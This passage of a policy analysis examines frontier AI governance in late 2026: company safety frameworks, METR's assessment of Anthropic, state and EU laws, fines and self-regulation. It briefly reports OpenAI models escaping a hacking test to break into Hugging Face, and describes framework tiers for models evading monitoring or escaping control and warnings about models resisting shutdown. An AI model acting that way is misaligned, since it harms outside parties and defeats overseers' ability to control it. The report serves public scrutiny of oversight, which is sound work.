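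Two stricter parts of the policy are hard to apply to this ruling. The first requires Anthropic to get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits too much. If the ruling rests on models that do not exist yet, Anthropic could argue that no current model is past the threshold. The second requires Anthropic to delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors' models, but METR studied only Anthropic, so its report cannot show whether those conditions apply.

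### What outsiders can verify

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes METR's conclusions public but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

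Under these terms, METR can tell readers that information is missing but cannot supply it. Most of its reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI are redacted, as are forecasts for future models, which matter a great deal to a ruling based on expected progress. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic ruled too late or exaggerated its progress to impress investors.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This concern is reasonable, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. Showing the evidence confidentially to a second reviewer or a government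 would address much of the concern. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

METR had a similar arrangement for an earlier study. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR posts explaining that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published, so they could withhold embarrassing facts, but they had no editorial control over its report.

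METR takes no payment for such reviews, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. Being unpaid makes METR more independent than a paid auditor, but it still needs companies to invite it back. Anthropic and METR continued to cooperate after METR criticized Anthropic's February report, which suggests that Anthropic will tolerate some criticism.

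### What embedded evaluators have changed

Embedded evaluators are meant to make such access routine. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same and named its first four evaluators in November. McCandlish stressed that METR's study of Anthropic was separate and had begun well before. Evaluators working under the new commitments do not seem to have published any findings yet, so it is too early to say whether they have changed a company's decision.

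METR's assessment found an important difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts, which no one could have noticed from the public report alone. Anthropic changed its ruling soon afterwards, but it had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so METR may have had little to do with the change.

Evaluators who stay inside a company could also notice problems before they become incidents. An evaluator with an employee's access to OpenAI in July might have learned that nobody was monitoring the prototype and asked to delay the test. But the evaluator would have needed to know about the test beforehand, and OpenAI's managers would have had to agree to the delay. Evaluators can assess and advise, but company leaders still decide what to train and release.

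## What binding laws add and what they also leave out

A company can ignore an embedded evaluator's advice to delay a risky test. New laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, require large developers to write a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and set fines for those that don't. But the laws let companies choose most of the thresholds and safeguards, and they cover jobs and market concentration little better than the frameworks do.

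### Four laws that build on company frameworks

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives few details, so the EU added a Code of Practice that resembles a company framework. Signatories define risk tiers, decide how much risk is acceptable and report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

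California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Legislators acknowledged in the text that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

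That limit can exempt a company at the frontier. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic's own 2024 revenue would have been too low for it to count as a large developer, so the law would not have required it to publish or follow a framework when it released Claude Opus 4.

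New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them. The American columns below draw mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
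|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Duty to publish a framework | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
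| Duty to follow it | Yes, for signatories of the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Audit | No yearly audit; the code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |
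| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

California makes more information public than the EU does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the reports that developers must post on their websites in California with those they send directly to regulators under the EU Act. However, the European Commission has stronger powers than California's Attorney General. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, while the Attorney General can sue for a fine.

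Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each large developer must hire an auditor that has no financial interest in it, and cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. Developers must give the auditor unredacted versions of their published documents, but may forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. They must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

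Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That change would have answered some of the complaints about companies judging their own conduct. But an auditor who checks compliance doesn't have to assess the quality of the framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects that accounting firms will often lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

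An early California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 53 that would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow. The legislature dropped that requirement. A later Assembly analysis lists further amendments, which cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of models in internal use out of the public reports.

### Which promises California can enforce

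According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, so a company that skips a test it promised to run may be breaking the law.

But the duty to comply applies to the document a company has written for California's SB 53, which may not be its best-known one. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but its promise to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could probably break that promise without breaching the duty to comply, although it might still be penalized for misleading statements. Anthropic similarly wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy.

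California also sets no minimum standard for what developers promise in their frameworks. A developer can weaken its thresholds and safeguards at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This rule would allow a change like Anthropic's removal of its duty to pause, even in a framework that SB 53 covers.

A company that faces fines for breaking specific promises has a reason to make vaguer ones. Only a minimum standard would remove that incentive, and none of the three states has set one for safeguards.

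### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for regulators

Legal duties have changed what OpenAI writes in its safety frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Those figures come almost directly from SB 53, so a legislature has lowered the threshold for economic damage at least a hundredfold.

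The same document covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary framework in 2025. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The EU's code requires signatories to assess this risk, which is very likely why OpenAI restored it. But OpenAI defines no risk tiers for manipulation. In the section on tiers, it calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI's general rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk still applies, but no particular test result would trigger it.

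OpenAI describes loss of control in more detail. Its middle tier describes a model that does the sustained work of a human expert and can reliably evade monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the top tier, the model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, and nobody can reliably detect whether it is escaping human control. The Preparedness Framework treated these risks mostly as research topics. OpenAI warns that the tiers may still change substantially, except where they concern self-improvement.

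The procedures are also firmer. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will review the whole framework at least once a year. OpenAI also names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, so a regulator knows which company to pursue. Outside experts have gained less, since OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" their views.

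Anthropic published its own compliance plan on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the plan covers cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control. Anthropic's current RSP has no threshold for cyberattack or nuclear weapons. Both companies list more dangers in their documents for regulators than in their voluntary ones, though OpenAI's document for regulators omits the duty to halt.

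### The Hugging Face incident under California's definitions

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them so narrowly that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the July break-in at Hugging Face.

| Kind of incident | Whether the break-in fits |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to model weights, causing death or injury | No, because there were no reported deaths or injuries |
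| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Probably not, because this requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, for want of a death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputable |

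The last kind of incident does not count if the deception happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the models then attacked a real company outside the test. A prosecutor could argue that the exception doesn't apply because OpenAI never meant to elicit an escape. OpenAI could reply that its models broke through the controls without deceiving anyone. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. This makes it harder for the state to learn from near misses.

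California's reporting requirement for internal use may be more useful. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers internal testing poorly, so the summaries inform a public authority about a stage that had been almost entirely private. They are confidential, and the office can only act on what the developer has chosen to assess.

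### The fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's prospectus provides real accounts to compare the fines with. Its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion is a firm figure, because American companies must include audited annual accounts when they go public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports interim figures from the version filed on 2 November, with revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Third-quarter revenue averaged about $184 million a day.

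| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Time to earn it at the latest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.02% | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.07% | 23 minutes |
| EU, based on 2025 turnover | $138 million | 3% | 18 hours |

The EU's fixed amount of €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. If the Commission fined Anthropic in 2027, it would use turnover for 2026, and 3% of turnover for the first nine months of that year is almost $1 billion. OpenAI is still private and publishes no audited accounts, but a source told Reuters that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. At that level, the maximum EU fine would be about $1.5 billion.

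Suppose Anthropic could release a model two weeks early by skipping a test, and the model raised revenue by 5% in those weeks. Two weeks of revenue is about $2.6 billion, so the company would gain roughly $129 million. One Californian fine would be less than 1% of that gain. An EU fine based on 2025 turnover would slightly exceed the gain, but with a 50% chance of being fined, the expected fine would be $69 million and skipping the test would still be profitable. If the maximum fine were $1 billion, even a 20% chance of receiving it would make the expected fine about $200 million, which is more than the gain.

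The example compares fines with revenue and ignores costs, so it exaggerates the gain. California could count several violations in one episode, although it would take about 138 maximum fines to match the EU's figure for 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, penalties depend on how serious the offence is, so a court could impose much less than the maximum. A company might fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine, but breaking a voluntary promise can also bring bad publicity.

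SB 53 also does little for people harmed by a model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law does not make developers liable for downstream harm. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

### How older laws reach a voluntary promise

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if the company misleads people about it. SB 53, for example, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule isn't limited to the compliance framework, so it could apply to a claim in the RSP, a system card or a blog post.

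Federal consumer law bans deceptive business practices more generally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against Facebook, which settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises to users. The settlement put Facebook under a binding order, and in 2019 the FTC fined it $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC could take similar action against a company that breaks the promises in its safety framework. It would have to show that the misleading claim mattered to customers, which may be difficult when few of them read these documents, though a bank or hospital might ask about safety before signing a contract.

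An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, and Axios reported that the inquiry concerned safety. The agency seems to have announced no charges or findings, so it is unclear whether it is looking for broken promises or something else.

Securities law became relevant to Anthropic when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue if a prospectus contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of models that might resist shutdown and of progress too fast for the company to evaluate new models properly. A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. That may be why, in the weeks before the sale, Anthropic kept amending its warning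 about accelerating research.

Securities law has produced more candour here than the RSP did, but it is designed to protect investors. Investors who sue usually have to show a financial loss, but breaking a safety promise might raise profits. A company that makes a sincere promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily lied. OpenAI has fewer disclosure obligations for now because its shares are not publicly traded, although fraud rules also apply to private share sales.

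Shareholders can't easily enforce safety promises by voting. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law allows holders of at least $2 million of shares in a listed company to sue over this duty, but not members of the public who own no shares, even if the company has harmed them.

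### Jobs and market power in frontier laws and in older statutes

The three American frontier laws cover neither jobs nor market concentration. Under their shared definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. If AI cost five million people $300 billion a year in wages, the loss would be 300 times the $1 billion threshold but still wouldn't count, because wages are not property damage, thousands of separate decisions by employers are not a single incident, and the model would have done none of the things listed.

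The EU defines systemic risk more widely, to include foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole", which could arguably cover mass unemployment. In practice, the code concentrates on the four dangers that OpenAI lists in its framework for regulators: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. A regulator who wanted to use the Act against job losses would have to start from the general phrase "society as a whole".

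Older employment and competition laws do more, because they apply to employers and dominant firms whatever technology they use.

| Law | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US WARN Act | Makes larger employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs | Jobs that employers never fill |
| EU Collective Redundancies Directive | Makes employers consult workers' representatives before large redundancies | Jobs that employers never fill |
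| US Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Bans discrimination against workers aged 40 and over | Workers in their twenties |
| Sherman Act, Section 2 | Bans firms from winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals | A monopoly won with a better product |
| Clayton Act, Section 7 | Bans mergers and many investments that may substantially reduce competition | Growth without acquisitions |
| EU ban on abuse of dominance | Allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Dominance without abuse |

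The employment laws fit the current evidence poorly. In the payroll data, young workers lost ground because employers hired fewer of them, and laws about layoffs don't cover reduced hiring. Newer rules deal mainly with how employers use AI on current staff and applicants. Examples include California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone and the AI Act's requirements for hiring and promotion software, which do not apply yet. An employer could obey all of these rules and still replace its junior staff with a model. Unemployment insurance would then help those who lost a job, but usually not graduates who had never had one.

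Competition law is a better fit. It already applies to the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have made in AI developers, and its fines can be larger than those in frontier laws. A fine of ten per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, for example, would be $459 million. But competition law does not stop a firm from becoming dominant by outperforming its rivals, which is how a lead from automated research would probably arise.

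The frontier laws require little on employment. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI may bring economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies did, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and committed $200 million to studying it with governments. No frontier law required Anthropic to spend this money, which is 200 times California's maximum fine for one violation, and none would penalise the company for stopping.

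A safety framework and a frontier statute therefore have much the same gap, but a legislature can fill it with other laws and has partly done so.

### Enforcement and the dispute over state laws

No regulator appears to have publicly fined a developer under these frontier rules by early December 2026, but it is too early to tell whether regulators will use their powers. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. California's law has been in force for almost a year, but incident reports there are confidential, so there may be investigations that outsiders don't know about. The state will publish its first annual summary of anonymised incidents in 2027.

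American state laws may also not last in their present form, because the federal government has spent much of the past year trying to override them, a practice known as pre-emption. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

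In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement arguing that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the agency has no authority to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these federal measures is a statute. They have still had some effect. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker, notice-based law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

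Political pressure also stopped a bill in Utah, where Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration prefers voluntary measures for large developers, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

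Pre-emption would be less of a loss if Congress replaced the state laws with something equally strong. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state frontier laws.

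*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate on 1 December at which Fiefia argued that states should keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to a three-year freeze because three years is "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard and warned that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His point is fair for AI law in general but has less force against the frontier laws, which put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and are nearly identical in the three states.

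The November midterm elections improved the prospects for stronger rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only less strict state laws. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Trump could veto such a bill, and Trahan has not released the full text.

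Her approach would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed, but it is not always easy to tell which law is stricter. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours but did not require audits, the federal deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one, while Illinois could keep its audit requirement. A state law that was stricter on one part of a duty and laxer on another would probably be challenged in court.

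## The case for relying on companies and the case against

If Congress passes a federal minimum, it will still have to decide how much to leave to the companies. Hardly anyone wants to leave them everything, but people disagree about how much voluntary rules can achieve and whether strict laws would do more harm than good while the technology is changing quickly.

### What companies can do better than legislatures

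Developers know their own models best. They have the training records, the unreleased versions and many of the people who know how to test them, while governments have far fewer resources. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the US government, has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Anthropic's evaluation contract with Accenture averages about 13 times as much per year. A regulator with so little money would have to believe much of what companies told it.

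Third Way, a think tank, concludes that Congress should fund CAISI properly and make vetting compulsory. Governments lack knowledge partly because they don't have access to the companies. METR could assess how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating only because Anthropic gave it access. A law can require such access, and may need to, because the company that knows most about a danger is also best able to hide it.

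Companies can also revise their rules faster than lawmakers can. Anthropic amended its policy four times in less than five months, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the political system to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to greet another tree, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, draws a different lesson, warning in a Washington Examiner opinion piece against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits.

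But the flexibility that lets a company quickly fix an outdated test also lets it drop an expensive promise just as quickly. A legislature can make the promise binding and still keep the tests current by putting the duty in a statute and letting an agency update the technical details, much as the EU did with its AI Act and code of practice. Anthropic made a similar proposal in June, suggesting that the government review the law's thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace limits on computing power with limits on capability.

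Voluntary action also lets companies show that a rule is workable before anyone imposes it. Anthropic met its own ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, so a competitor can't easily claim that such safeguards are impossible. But companies test only the rules they are willing to adopt. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to improve later ones may show that a company can tolerate a two-week delay, but it won't show whether one could tolerate the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

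Finally, a careful company may lead its rivals to become more careful. Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy relies mainly on competition for staff, but he says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and that the strategy works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. There is some evidence that rivals follow, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and companies copied the idea of a safety framework before any law required one.

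thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment mechanism but thinks it could mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with the decision, and other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing towards more powerful AI at the same time, so it pulls its rivals along in that race too.

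The mechanism probably works best for practices that recruits can see and that require little of the company, such as publishing a report. It did not work for the promise to pause, which Anthropic itself dropped in February.

### Private regulators as a middle course

Some people want to keep the companies' expertise and speed without letting each company judge itself. Under Ball's proposal for private governance, a public authority would license private regulators, and developers could choose to join one. Each regulator would set standards, audit its members and certify those that complied. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The state could revoke the licence of a regulator that ignored violations.

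Congress has considered a related idea, independent verification organisations. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that these would bring money and talent into a neglected field. The best independent testers, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, currently "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

Developers could choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for their ratings. Ball's scheme relies on the threat that a bad regulator would lose its licence, so it needs a public authority competent enough to notice one.

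Amodei would also reject the reward Ball offers. He wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety rule. That would protect victims better, but it would give developers less reason to join a voluntary scheme. If joining were compulsory, developers would not need the reward.

### Four objections to self-governance

The simplest objection is that outsiders can't make a company keep a purely voluntary promise. Employees can resign, customers can leave and evaluators can complain, but none of them can stop a release. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, argued in May that models had become too important to national security for the government to rely on developers' discretion alone. Defenders of voluntary frameworks can point out that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research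 to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although no frontier law clearly required it to. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it chose the investigators, and another company might not have invited anyone.

Critics also object that the company writes its own rules, interprets them, judges whether it has complied and decides when to change them. Doctors and lawyers also govern themselves, but in many countries a statute gives their professional bodies the power to strike off members, and those bodies do not profit from a particular member's work. An embedded evaluator can help judge compliance, but the company still writes, interprets and changes the rules.

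A third problem is that one company can undo the work of the rest. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's own argument that if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, it can endanger the public. If six companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise for a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Even at 95% each, it is only about 74%.

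In practice each company's decision depends on what the others do, because a company may relax its own safeguards when a rival does. A law with real penalties would make each company more likely to comply and would give the others less excuse to copy one that didn't. But a national law leaves the same problem between countries. InfoCom notes that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and remote data centres, so that American companies can be careful without falling behind. That might give them more time, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

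The last objection would apply even to a company that wrote excellent rules and always followed them. Such a company would still be deciding how much catastrophic risk everyone else must accept, and its expertise does not give it the authority to do that. An engineer may understand a dam better than the people living below it, but those people are still entitled to a say in how safe it must be. A legislature has a better claim to decide because voters can remove its members, whereas the public did not elect Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

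A defender could reply that somebody has to decide while there is no law, and that a careful decision is better than a careless one. Legislatures don't represent everyone at risk either, since a pathogen made with an American model could kill people who have no vote in the United States. These are good reasons for companies to have frameworks until a law exists, but poor reasons for them to keep deciding once a legislature is ready to.

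### Lessons from chemicals, nuclear power and air pollution

Researchers have studied several industries that tried to govern themselves, including the American chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the industry's main trade association had created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety practices that members had to adopt.

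King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity, and compared the result with emissions from plants of similar size in the same line of business. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but they found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than other firms.

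King and Lenox suggest that the programme failed because it had no explicit sanctions, so a dirty firm could join for the good reputation and change little. Firms chose whether to join rather than being assigned at random, and dirtier firms were more likely to join. King and Lenox tried to adjust for this difference but may not have removed all of it. They could compare members with non-members only because federal law required plants to report their emissions.

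The nuclear industry did better. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants realised that one operator's accident could ruin them all. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades them. It shows the grades privately to the industry's chief executives, so those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

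Rees (1994) studied INPO through interviews and documents for *Hostages of Each Other*, and credits it with improving how operators ran their plants. But he also describes the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top leadership changed.

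Rees could not compare INPO members with non-members because every American nuclear operator had joined. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused. Still, the Peach Bottom case suggests that private criticism works much better when a regulator can close the plant.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations under a federal programme that offered reduced penalties in return. These facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and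 Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Together the studies suggest six conditions that help self-regulation work.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can compare companies' performance | Partly: companies publish test results but control access to most other evidence |
| Someone can penalise a company that falls behind | Weakly: no industry body can, and American fines are small |
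| A regulator already watches closely | Partly in the EU, hardly at all in the United States |
| One company's accident would hurt the others | Partly |
| Companies can share lessons without losing business | Seldom |
| Companies that make promises have a good record | Mixed |

The fifth condition may be the hardest for AI to meet. American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so they rarely lost customers by explaining safety problems to each other. AI developers compete directly, which is partly why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report.

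AI companies share a reputation, but so far one company's failure has not done the others much visible harm. Four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. An accident as frightening as Three Mile Island might change the industry's attitude, but a safety system that works only after such an accident would be a poor substitute for law.

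### Three joint pledges in late 2026

Governments and companies made three new joint statements between September and December. These statements could have supplied some of the missing conditions, especially common measurements and outside checks.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. The conservative Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, engage an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

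Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation for now. Under the accord, the auditor will examine whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the results. The accord therefore does little for outsiders who want to compare companies, though the board committees could make bad news harder for executives to ignore.

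Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He also criticised a voluntary, unpublished framework for testing models in a statement titled *Cato's Londoño: Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone*.

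The Paris call of 9 November has more signatories and more detailed promises. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations, including SaferAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan, though Japan seems to have attended without being one of the first signatories.

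ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build mechanisms for shutting the models down. The signatories promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage.

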